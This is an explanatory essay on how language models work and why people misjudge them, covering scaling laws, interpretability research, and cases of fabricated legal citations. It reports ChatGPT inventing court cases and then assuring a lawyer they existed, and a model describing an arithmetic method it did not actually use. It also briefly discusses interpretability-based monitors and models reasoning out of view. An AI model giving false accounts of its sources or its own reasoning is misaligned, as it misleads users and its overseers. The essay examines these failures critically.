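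It's harder to say how fast a particular ability will improve. The best models still struggled with Slay the Spire, a strategy video game, half a year before Mantell and Stewart wrote about it, but by then they were winning more than nine games in ten at its basic difficulty. At the highest difficulty, the best model won only 20% of games, while top human players win an estimated 85%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than expected from the earlier trend. This fits Todd's finding that most forecasters underestimated recent progress.

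A new version of a model can also be worse at the tasks a particular user cares about, even if its average score rises. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol did better overall than GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 14 points lower on one test for coding agents, because it was more likely to leave out key facts.

### What makes an algorithm predictable?

Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) argue in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* that the complexity of language models doesn't prevent people from predicting their behavior, although people often assume it does. You can predict what happens when you turn a refrigerator's dial without understanding the physics. You can probably also predict how a language model will sort social media posts into political and non-political, even though it uses billions of weights to do so.

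According to their theory, people can predict an algorithm if and only if it meets three conditions. It must be *available*, meaning it uses a concept people know and would think of. It must be *compact*, meaning its behaviour amounts to one coherent idea rather than a mixture of several. And it must be *aligned*, which here means it applies the concept as the person would.

To test this, the researchers showed each of 1,250 people a feed of political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, without explaining how the algorithm worked. Participants then looked at pairs of new posts and predicted which one the algorithm would rank higher. They did best with algorithms that met all three conditions, and little better than chance with the rest. Some of the predictable algorithms used a language model, and some of the unpredictable ones only counted certain terms.

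The experiment was about ranking posts, and choosing between two posts is much easier than predicting what a chatbot will write. It also tested predictions of what an algorithm would do, not of whether it would be right. But the three conditions help explain why chatbots are hard to predict. Asking a chatbot whether a receipt is for fuel probably meets all three, because everyone knows what fuel is, the request involves one idea, and the model will nearly always apply that idea as you would.

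A general question such as "what can this chatbot do?" fails at least two of the conditions. The answer isn't compact, because no single idea covers proving theorems, guessing at facts and misreading an experiment. It isn't aligned, because people judge difficulty by what is hard for people. It may not be available either, because whether a model finishes an answer can depend on the size of its token budget, and most users have never heard of a token budget.

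Popowski and colleagues also asked participants how they thought the algorithm worked. Participants were drawn to theories that met all three conditions, and when no theory did, they traded one condition off against another. This may partly explain the appeal of the two mistaken views of chatbots, "it understands whatever I mean" and "it looks up the answer". Each is a single familiar idea, so it is available and compact, and fails only on alignment. The accurate account, that a model's success depends on the task, the wording, the version and the software around it, is harder to keep in mind and gives less definite predictions.

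The electrician can still make her chatbot more predictable by leaving it less to work out. If she writes down that half of the phone bill counts as a business expense and that sales tax doesn't count at all, the chatbot no longer has to infer how she usually handles them and only has to work out what each receipt is for. It will occasionally misread a receipt, but she will know what kind of mistake to look for.

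## How much do researchers understand?

The engineers who built the electrician's chatbot could tell her exactly what arithmetic it performed on her receipts. They could also predict fairly well how much a larger model would improve at predicting text. But if she asked why it counted half of her phone bill, they could probably give her only part of an answer, even with full access to the model. So "it's only maths" and "nobody knows how it works" can both be true, because the first is about what the model computes and the second is about why those computations produce a particular answer.

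### What the developers know exactly

A language model is a very long series of simple calculations, carried out by a program its developers wrote. Most current models are transformers, which have two main kinds of layer. Attention layers move information between tokens, so that the calculation at the word "it" can use a noun from ten words earlier. The other layers process the information at each token, using large numbers of simple units called neurons. Developers can stop the calculation at any point, read every number, change one and run the rest again, which neuroscientists cannot do with a human brain.

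Developers know the training procedure just as well, but they don't know everything in the text they train on, because nobody can read trillions of words. Outsiders know even less, because most companies keep the details of their best models secret.

Researchers can't tell what the training procedure will produce just by knowing how it works. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) compare this problem to biology in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The basic principles of evolution are straightforward, but they have produced enormously complex living things. Similarly, people designed a simple training algorithm, which produced mechanisms that nobody designed.

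### What scaling laws predict

Researchers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. For each token in a text, they calculate the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. The loss is the average of these numbers, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Loss falls in a regular way as models and their training texts grow, and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of different sizes at DeepMind and fitted this formula to the results:

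L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of weights in the model, and D is the number of tokens in its training text. E is the loss that would remain however large N and D became, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will say next. A and B are constants. The researchers estimated α at 0.34 and β at 0.28, so ten times as many weights cuts A / N^α by slightly more than half, and ten times as much text cuts B / D^β by slightly less than half.

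DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of 1.99. For about the same amount of computing, the formula gives a loss of 1.94 for a model with only 70 billion weights but 1.4 trillion tokens. DeepMind trained this smaller model, Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests. Reducing the loss from 1.99 to 1.94 raises the geometric average of the probabilities a model gives to the real next token from about 13.6% to 14.4%.

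A developer can use the formula to decide how much text to buy for the next model, but it doesn't predict what that model will be able to do with jokes, mileage claims or mathematical proofs. Sam Altman could therefore plan a new model and still describe its abilities as a guessing game. Scaling laws resemble the growth charts that doctors use for children, which can predict a child's height at ten quite well but don't explain how bones grow.

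### How a model plans a rhyme

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a trained network. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. One of their questions was how the model writes a rhyming couplet. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added a line about hunger that ended with "rabbit".

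The researchers expected the model to improvise, writing the second line word by word and looking for a rhyme only at the end. To check, they first built a stand-in for the model that was easier to interpret, because a single neuron often seems to respond to several unrelated things. They replaced the neurons with 30 million "features", each of which is active only occasionally and often corresponds to something a person can name, such as a place or a rhyming sound.

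For this one couplet, the researchers then traced which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the final word. They found that the sound of "it" activated features for words that rhyme with "grab it", including "rabbit" and "habit". These features were active at the line break, before the model started the second line.

This trace described the stand-in, so Lindsey and colleagues tested it on the real model. When they suppressed the features for the planned words, or added a feature for "green" found in another poem, the probabilities for the last word changed. They tried the same change at other points in the couplet, but it had an effect only at the line break. That is hard to explain if the model chose its rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

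The model still writes one token at a time, but its calculation for one token can prepare for much later ones. The model in Tufino's game of Twenty Questions may therefore have favoured a lamp from the start, but researchers could find that out only by examining its internal calculations.

The method has serious limits. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either their tool missed the plan in the rest or the model doesn't always make one. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and even then it explained only a small part of what the model was doing. They acknowledge that the examples they published are the successes. The stand-in also uses the real model's attention patterns without explaining them, so it can't show why the model took information from one word and not another. The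 rabbit example shows that this model sometimes plans ahead, but not how often.

### Turning internal activity into sentences

Tracing features takes skill and patience, and someone has to work out what each feature means. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that instead produces a written description of an activation, the list of numbers that a network has computed at some point in a text.

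The researchers trained two copies of a language model to work as a pair. One copy receives an activation and writes an English description of it. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation's numbers. Training rewards the pair when the reconstructed numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to contain information about the activation. The tested pairs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

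The researchers also tried the carrot couplet on Claude Opus 4.6, a much more capable model than Haiku. The description of the model's activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and had the second copy turn both versions into numbers. They then added the difference between them to the model's activation. When the change was large enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some results were odd, such as hunger like "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

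The tool also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian when a message was written entirely in English. One such message mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had identified the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to search the training data, where they found faulty examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a response still in its original language.

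A user who suddenly received a reply in Russian might well have found it uncanny. The cause was an ordinary clerical mistake in preparing data. But nobody could have found the mistake by reading the program's code, which was working as intended.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions can be false. A language model writes them and can make things up, as it can in a chat. For instance, when a text is about a historical dynasty, a description may name a king whom the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and a claim is more likely to be true if it appears at several neighbouring tokens, so the researchers look for repeated claims and check them with other methods.

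### Are the networks tidier than they look?

Researchers built most of these tools because they had decided that individual neurons responded to too many unrelated things to study directly. One neuron in an image-recognition network, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neuron for unrelated concepts.

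In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, who had helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others had misread that evidence. He reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which he treats each neuron's positive and negative outputs as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90% of the poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

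Cammarata thinks much of the apparent muddle comes from neurons that branch out as they learn. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had two unrelated jobs. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis and admits that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job.

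In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied both what makes each neuron active and what it adds to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model is active for two otherwise unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel of John, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

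Knowing what every neuron does would still not explain an answer, just as knowing every word in a contract doesn't tell you what the contract requires. The number of neurons matters too. In the companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and other colleagues of Cammarata at the interpretability company Goodfire argue that neurons are sparse, meaning that only a small share of them matter at any moment. In one test, a model selected which of its parts to use for each token, and the researchers kept only the 320 most active of the 4,096 neurons in those parts. The model's loss rose by just 2.9%.

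*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, repeated this kind of test on 23 open models. It set the same limit on the rise in loss and counted how many neurons each model needed. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the largest model needed a smaller share of its neurons than the smallest (21.5% against 37.9%). But because it has far more neurons, it needed about 286,000 for each token, compared with about 14,000 in the smallest. At that rate, a reply of 300 tokens would involve about 86 million neuron activities, and a person would need some way to summarize them even if each one had a perfect label.

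This doesn't refute Cammarata, since a network can be both large and tidy. inneratom-ai hasn't yet tested the claim about 90% of neuron poles. Goodfire also has a commercial interest in the subject. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while OpenAI and Goodfire discussed a possible acquisition or partnership. A large potential buyer's interest shows that the work might be valuable, but other researchers will have to repeat the audits.

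Some of the largest teams have meanwhile adopted less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards methods that directly solve safety problems. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks fully by taking them apart into components, but it now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proven difficult, whereas translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but doesn't consider them reliable enough to be its main line of defence.

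One reason for the change is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better at this than earlier Claude models. Researchers can therefore learn a great deal about networks and still fall behind, because more of the reasoning they want to follow now happens inside the networks.

These changes of plan don't prove that full understanding is impossible. A team can give up a long project because something else is more urgent, and Lindsey gives urgent reasons, including recent incidents in which AI systems attacked real computers. Cammarata thinks the outlook for the longer project has improved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from about a dozen companies, universities and other groups, lists the gaps in understanding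 as problems to work on.

### Does this ignorance support the magical picture?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn how little developers understand their own systems. On its interpretability page, Anthropic also calls it surprising that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

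Researchers know all the arithmetic a language model performs, and they have traced parts of how particular models handle rhymes, capital cities and foreign languages. "Nobody really knows" is therefore too strong if taken literally, but it is about right for how a model arrives at most of its answers. This limited understanding is also a good reason not to think of a model as ordinary software, since the makers of a payroll program can look up the rule that produced a payslip.

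"Nobody can explain this answer" can mean that nobody has explained it yet, that no explanation is short enough for a person to follow, or that no explanation exists. Only the last would make a model magical, and it is false, because the complete record of the calculation accounts for every token. That record is an explanation of a sort, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know why the chatbot counted half of the phone bill.

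Nobody knows whether every answer has a *short* explanation. The reply in Russian turned out to have one, but the choice between two equally good words in a letter may depend on thousands of small influences, and a short explanation would leave most of them out. People have the same difficulty explaining why a war broke out or why a song became popular, so the lack of a short explanation is not a reason to think a model is magical.

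Amodei himself argued that researchers should close the gap. His essay set Anthropic the goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, which would make no sense if models were beyond explanation. Lindsey's verdict on the current monitors suggests that Anthropic is still well short of that goal.

Even writers who reject the idea that AI is magic find it hard to avoid the vocabulary of magic. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) agrees with the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", like electricity, but objects that "normal" makes the systems sound more understandable than they are. Its main example is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. For about a day in May 2025, Grok answered questions on many subjects with debunked claims about a "white genocide" in South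 Africa.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci blamed Grok's strange failure that month on its standing instructions. Her evidence was Grok's own answer, which the Prospect column acknowledges may have been plausible but false. If she was right, the failure came from a badly written sentence that an engineer could delete. The column nevertheless ends by comparing AI companies to people who summon demons and try to hold them inside circles of power. This resembles what Campolo and Crawford called enchanted determinism, except that the column does not present the systems as especially accurate.

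### The folk theories of experts

Experts can also be wrong about things that somebody has already explained. Lin collects slogans that journalists, critics and researchers use for language models, such as "glorified autocomplete", "bullshit generators" and "superhuman reasoners". He draws four distinctions to show where these folk theories exaggerate. The first is between pretraining and the finished product, and the second is between the whole distribution of possible continuations and any one reply. The third separates the model's weights from the text it is currently processing and from files stored elsewhere. The fourth is between being good at a task and being an agent with beliefs and intentions.

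He then uses these distinctions to sort out six common misconceptions.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it confuses |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Pretraining does teach them to predict the next token | The training task and the finished product |
| Models produce the average of the internet | They learn from a huge amount of ordinary text | The whole distribution and the samples people happen to see |
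| Models just memorize their training text | They can reproduce some passages word for word | Patterns in the weights and stored documents |
| Models remember everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed during a chat, but products may save notes | Weights, current text and outside storage |
| Post-training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do have separate filters | Changes to the weights and software around them |
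| Models think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at tasks and agency |

These mistakes are rarely the ones the Searchlight poll found. An expert who calls a chatbot "just autocomplete" has the mechanism roughly right, unlike the 45% who chose the database. The expert's mistake is to add "just", which turns a description of how the model writes into a claim about what it can do. This may lead the expert to underestimate the model's abilities, whereas members of the public who believe in the database may expect too much accuracy.

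The belief that language models can only produce a bland average of the internet is easy to test. If bland writing were mathematically inevitable, changing the instructions or the temperature would make no difference. Lin attributes most of the blandness to companies' choices, such as cautious standing instructions and training that favours safe, generic phrasing. He also points out that programs combining a model with an automatic checker have found new mathematical constructions by searching through unusual ideas and keeping the ones that work.

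Mistakes about the product can also lead people to misjudge how useful a model is. Lin describes a 2024 trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored only two percentage points higher than those with conventional resources, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a later trial with the same cases, doctors and AI each made an assessment, and the AI then combined the two. These doctors scored 82% to 85%, against 75% for those using conventional resources. Someone who knew only about the two-point difference in the first trial might have concluded that the model was poor at diagnosis.

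Lin finds similar confusions in academic publishers' rules for authors. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science state that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin objects that this treats creative and critical thinking as all-or-nothing abilities, and that editors would do better to ask which tasks a particular system does reliably. He analyzes slogans and policies but doesn't measure how many experts believe them, and some people who say "autocomplete" at a conference may only be trying to reassure the audience.

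### What "stochastic parrots" originally meant

The best-known of these slogans, "stochastic parrots", comes from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. "Stochastic" means involving chance. Bender and her colleagues argued, among other things, that a language model stitches words together without reference to what they mean.

As Lin explains, this was one part of a much broader criticism. The paper also covered the size of the models, the sources of their training text, and the harm that human-sounding synthetic text can do. Someone could believe that language models understand a good deal and still share all these worries. More capable models could make synthetic text more harmful.

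People now mostly use the phrase to mean that a model can't really do anything. This doesn't follow from the original argument, and it is hard to reconcile with GPT-4's 16-point lead over the doctors in the first diagnosis trial. Test scores don't settle the separate question of whether a model attaches any meaning to its words, since a pocket calculator also gets its sums right and hardly anyone thinks it understands them.

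### Do language models understand?

Lin writes that current systems don't have human-like understanding, unified beliefs or intentions, or conscious experience, citing an earlier paper of his own. His reasons are that they have no body, don't keep learning while people use them, and lack a stable internal state. He grants them "functional understanding", the ability to use information appropriately across different tasks. Yet he concludes that his framework doesn't settle whether language models genuinely understand.

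These statements are consistent only if "human-like" is an important qualification. A chatbot doesn't learn about rain by getting wet, so if understanding has to be human-like in that sense, few researchers would disagree with Lin. They disagree about whether there is another kind of understanding. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton has argued that there is, because a system can't become very good at predicting the next word without understanding what came before it.

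Researchers were almost evenly split in the last large survey on whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 480 people who work on natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language, and found that 51% agreed and 49% disagreed. The survey took place before ChatGPT came out, so opinions may have changed since. The question was also about what such a model could do in principle, so people who agreed didn't necessarily think that any model at the time understood anything.

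Interpretability research offers some evidence on whether a model works out its answers or recalls them. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". The model could have memorized a similar sentence, but the researchers found that features for Texas became active as an intermediate step. When they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". They also found a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so the model was both working out the answer and, to some extent, recalling an association.

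This is good evidence that models don't only repeat strings of words, at least for this model and this sentence. A record of familiar phrases wouldn't produce Sacramento when someone swapped the state partway through the calculation. If "understanding" means having the right internal structure and using it correctly, the result is evidence that the model understands.

The experiment won't persuade someone who thinks that understanding Texas requires having been somewhere, or having had any experience at all. That person can accept every detail of the experiment and still say that the model manipulates symbols in a well-organized way. More experiments of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement, which is about what "understanding" means rather than what happens inside the network.

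Whether a system has conscious experience is at least supposed to be a question of fact rather than a choice of words. Lin rules it out for current models. Most AI researchers in a survey by Dreksler and colleagues came close to ruling it out, but a minority gave a much higher probability that an AI with experiences already existed.

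## What do mistaken expectations cost, and what corrects them?

A wrong idea of how chatbots work does little harm until someone acts on it. In March 2023, lawyers for Roberto Mata, who was suing the airline Avianca over a knee injury, cited a series of earlier decisions to a federal court in New York. Avianca's lawyers replied that they couldn't find most of the decisions, at least six of which ChatGPT had made up.

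### A "super search engine"

Steven Schwartz, who did the research, had practised law for about thirty years. His firm's subscription to a legal database gave him limited access to federal cases, and he had heard about ChatGPT from his family and the press. In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel (2023) quotes Schwartz's testimony that he assumed ChatGPT was "like a super search engine".

Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the deadline for suing it. ChatGPT gave a general argument without citing any cases. When he asked for case law, then for specific rulings, then for more cases, it made them up. A search engine that found no matching cases would have returned no results.

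The invented cases looked authentic at a glance. One, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, named three real judges. Schwartz looked for it elsewhere and couldn't find it. Someone who knew that ChatGPT composes its answers would have suspected that the case was invented, but Schwartz testified that he thought ChatGPT was "finding that case somewhere" and that it might be unpublished or hard to get. Anyone who takes ChatGPT for a super search engine will expect it to find things that other search engines miss, so the failed search didn't show Schwartz that his belief was wrong.

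This is unusually direct evidence of a link between a belief and a harm, since Schwartz described the belief under oath. But he was also trying to avoid punishment, and an honest misunderstanding is easier to forgive than carelessness. Castel rejected his claim that in early May, long after Avianca and the court had failed to find the cases, he still couldn't imagine ChatGPT inventing them. Damien Charlotin's database of such decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records a $5,000 fine, which the two lawyers and their firm had to pay jointly. Castel imposed it largely because they had stood by the fake cases, and he wrote that things would look quite different if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

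The second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, signed the document without reading any of the cases. He did so because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years, so his mistake did not depend on any belief about AI.

### More than two thousand cases

By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had found 2,334 legal cases involving hallucinated material, according to Robert (2026) in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that more than 800 cases involve licensed lawyers, but most involve people representing themselves.

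Charlotin has been logging fewer cases: 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in just under eight weeks of the fourth. He thinks this is mainly because models and tools have improved, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". Some of the decline may disappear as he finds more of the recent decisions. His database also covers only cases where a court dealt with the problem, so it leaves out any invention that nobody noticed.

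These figures show that people file things they haven't checked, but not what those people believed. A tenant fighting an eviction without a lawyer may know that ChatGPT invents cases and use it anyway because the alternative is to file nothing. Unless someone has explained themselves, as Schwartz did, we can only infer that they pictured the model as a database.

The same goes for science. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were to works that don't exist. These were especially common in fields that had taken up AI quickly and among small teams of early-career authors. Some of those authors may have thought the model looked up its references, while others may have meant to check them and run out of time.

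### A refund for a funeral flight

On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. The airline's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for its reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and a page the chatbot linked to gave the correct policy. Moffatt bought full-price tickets there and back, applied for the reduced fare within a week and didn't get it.

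The case went to a British Columbia tribunal that handles small claims, and Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, awarded $650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Campolo and Crawford feared this excuse, though a company can make a legal argument that no one there believes.

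It is unclear whether the chatbot used a language model. Air Canada didn't tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was, and the law firm McMillan points out in *A Word of Caution* that the decision leaves open whether it used AI at all. The conversation happened almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. An employee may have typed the wrong rule into a script.

Moffatt's expectation was also sensible. Rivers found it reasonable to rely on the chatbot, since a customer can't know that one part of an airline's website is accurate and another isn't. Teaching customers how language models work would be a strange remedy when the airline could check its own chatbot.

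### Fixing it once

When Moffatt complained, an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. If the chatbot followed a script, changing one sentence would have fixed the problem permanently.

With a language model, the airline could correct the document the model reads from, add an instruction about bereavement fares, and ask the question again to check the fix. One correct answer would show very little. If a model passes n tests without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as about 3/n (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Twenty correct answers are compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. If a thousand customers a month ask about bereavement fares, a 1% failure rate would still mean about ten wrong answers a month.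 The calculation also assumes that customers word their questions as the testers do.

A manager who expects a fault to stay fixed would stop testing after the first good answer, and nobody would notice when the fault came back. This harm is hard to document. Even the Air Canada case doesn't show that anyone expected a permanent fix, because the representative promised only an update.

### Asking a chatbot what went wrong

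The magical picture also leads to mistakes because people who think a model already knows what they mean have little reason to look for assumptions it has made. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), one student complained that a model can answer "by filling in assumptions that you as the prompter have not included". The electrician may not notice that her chatbot has made up a rule for the phone bill, because the chatbot gives the total without any sign that it had to guess.

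Some people who notice a mistake ask the chatbot about it. Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case. ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist" and that he could find it on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main commercial databases of American law. In his first statement to the court, Schwartz presented such replies as assurances that had misled him. Twelve days later he said they had confirmed his growing suspicion that ChatGPT answered without regard for the truth, and Castel counted the change of story against him.

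People also ask why a mistake happened. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) collects examples of ChatGPT correcting itself in conversations with students. In one it wrote, "I made an error in the calculation. Let me correct it." In another it apologized for the confusion and gave an answer that contradicted its previous one. These replies sound like a person admitting a mistake, and a student could easily take them as reports of what had gone wrong inside the model.

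But a model writes its explanation one token at a time, like any other text, and nothing checks the explanation against the calculation that produced the mistake. Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the planned rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also looked at how it adds 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, and the model answered correctly. When they asked how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the one, which was not the method it had used.

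A chatbot's explanation of its mistake can still be useful when the user can check it. If the chatbot says it misread a 7 as a 1 on the third receipt, the electrician can look at the receipt. She can't check a claim that it was "being too hasty", and that claim doesn't tell her what to do differently. A made-up cause could also waste her time. She might photograph forty receipts again because the chatbot blamed blurred pictures, when it had been counting sales tax.

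It isn't known how many users take such explanations literally, but even careful observers sometimes do, as Zeynep Tufekci did with Grok's.

### The cost of giving up

People who stop using a good tool after one mistake also lose something, but databases of court cases don't record that loss. The experiments on algorithm aversion showed this pattern with statistical forecasts, but there is less evidence about chatbots. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 299 American users about chatbots that handle conflicting information badly, for instance by dropping a correct answer when someone suggests a false one. More than half said they would trust such a chatbot less and use it less. That response is reasonable when a fault is repeated, and what people say they would do may differ from what they do.

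One mistake is poor evidence of how often a tool fails. Suppose the chatbot gets one of the electrician's first ten receipts wrong. Its true error rate could be from under 1% to about 45%, again with 95% confidence. Someone who expects a computer to be either always right or broken will conclude from this one mistake that the chatbot is broken.

Whether she should give up depends more on how long it takes to check the work. If sorting forty receipts by hand takes two hours, and the chatbot takes five minutes plus forty minutes of her time for checking, she saves more than an hour even if she has to correct several entries. For a legal argument, where checking means reading every case in full, the saving may be small or nonexistent, so a lawyer who goes back to researching by hand isn't necessarily overreacting.

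### Lower trust or better judgement?

People can trust a chatbot too much or too little, so a remedy that only makes them more suspicious will help in some cases and hurt in others. Suppose people see 100 answers, half of them wrong, and rate how likely each one is to be right.

| | Average rating of right answers | Average rating of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 85% | 80% |
| Warning on every answer | 55% | 50% |
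| Warning only on doubtful answers | 80% | 40% |

A warning on every answer brings people's ratings much closer to the true success rate of 50%, but it doesn't help them tell which answers are wrong, and it makes them doubt the right ones too. People's judgement improves only in the third row.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both things. The first is calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. They sorted people's ratings into bins, such as all the ratings between 80% and 90%, and calculated the expected calibration error:

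ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |conf(B_m) − acc(B_m)|

Here |B_m| is the number of ratings in bin m, N is the total number of ratings, conf(B_m) is the bin's average confidence, and acc(B_m) is the share of its answers that were right. If people are 85% sure of answers that are right 55% of the time, that bin has an error of 0.30. The second measure, discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination.

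In the study, 301 American participants each judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o. They saw the model's answer and explanation but not the probability the model assigned to the answer. Those probabilities distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones quite well, with discrimination scores of 0.75, 0.75 and 0.78 for the three models. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59, 0.60 and 0.59, so the explanations left out much of the information the probabilities gave about which answers were doubtful.

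Participants also overestimated how often the models were right, with a calibration error of about 0.29 for GPT-3.5. Part of this comes from the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions to cover all levels of model confidence, so they included more hard ones than usual. GPT-3.5 got only 55% of its set right, and someone with a fair idea of how it did on ordinary questions would have been too confident here. But the choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, because the models' own probabilities did this much better on the same questions.

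People trusted an answer more when it came with a longer explanation, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than when they saw a single sentence stating how sure the model was.

### Saying "I'm not sure" at the right time

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure" of an answer, regardless of the model's internal probability. People's confidence followed the wording, so wording that doesn't match that probability can lower trust in a good answer or raise it in a bad one.

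The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the hidden probability, such as "not sure" on an answer with a low probability. Calibration and discrimination both improved in this subset. Matched wording therefore helped people tell which answers to doubt, as well as making them more suspicious.

But it didn't help them answer the questions. On the multiple-choice tests, participants gave their own answers after reading the model's, and these were no more accurate when the wording matched. They mostly lacked the specialist knowledge to do better. Across all the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to someone who can look it up or ask an expert.

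The researchers used ratings they already had to simulate a chatbot that matched its wording to its confidence, so no participant actually used one. The study's models are old, and its questions had short answers. A reply of several paragraphs about a tenancy dispute might need a separate "not sure" for every claim, and users might stop reading those caveats.

### Showing more than one answer

A chat window usually shows one answer, so users don't see that the model might have given another. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) tested the effect of showing people ten answers. They gave 19 people at their university, nearly all graduate students, one of four questions each. Everyone saw a single answer from GPT-4, a set of ten answers, and another set of ten with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. Questionnaires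 about trust, effort and how human the system seemed found no significant differences between the three formats. With so few people, the study could have detected only a large effect.

One interviewee who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", which was a fair judgement. Another, who asked who invented the light bulb, thought the different answers showed how much the model knew.

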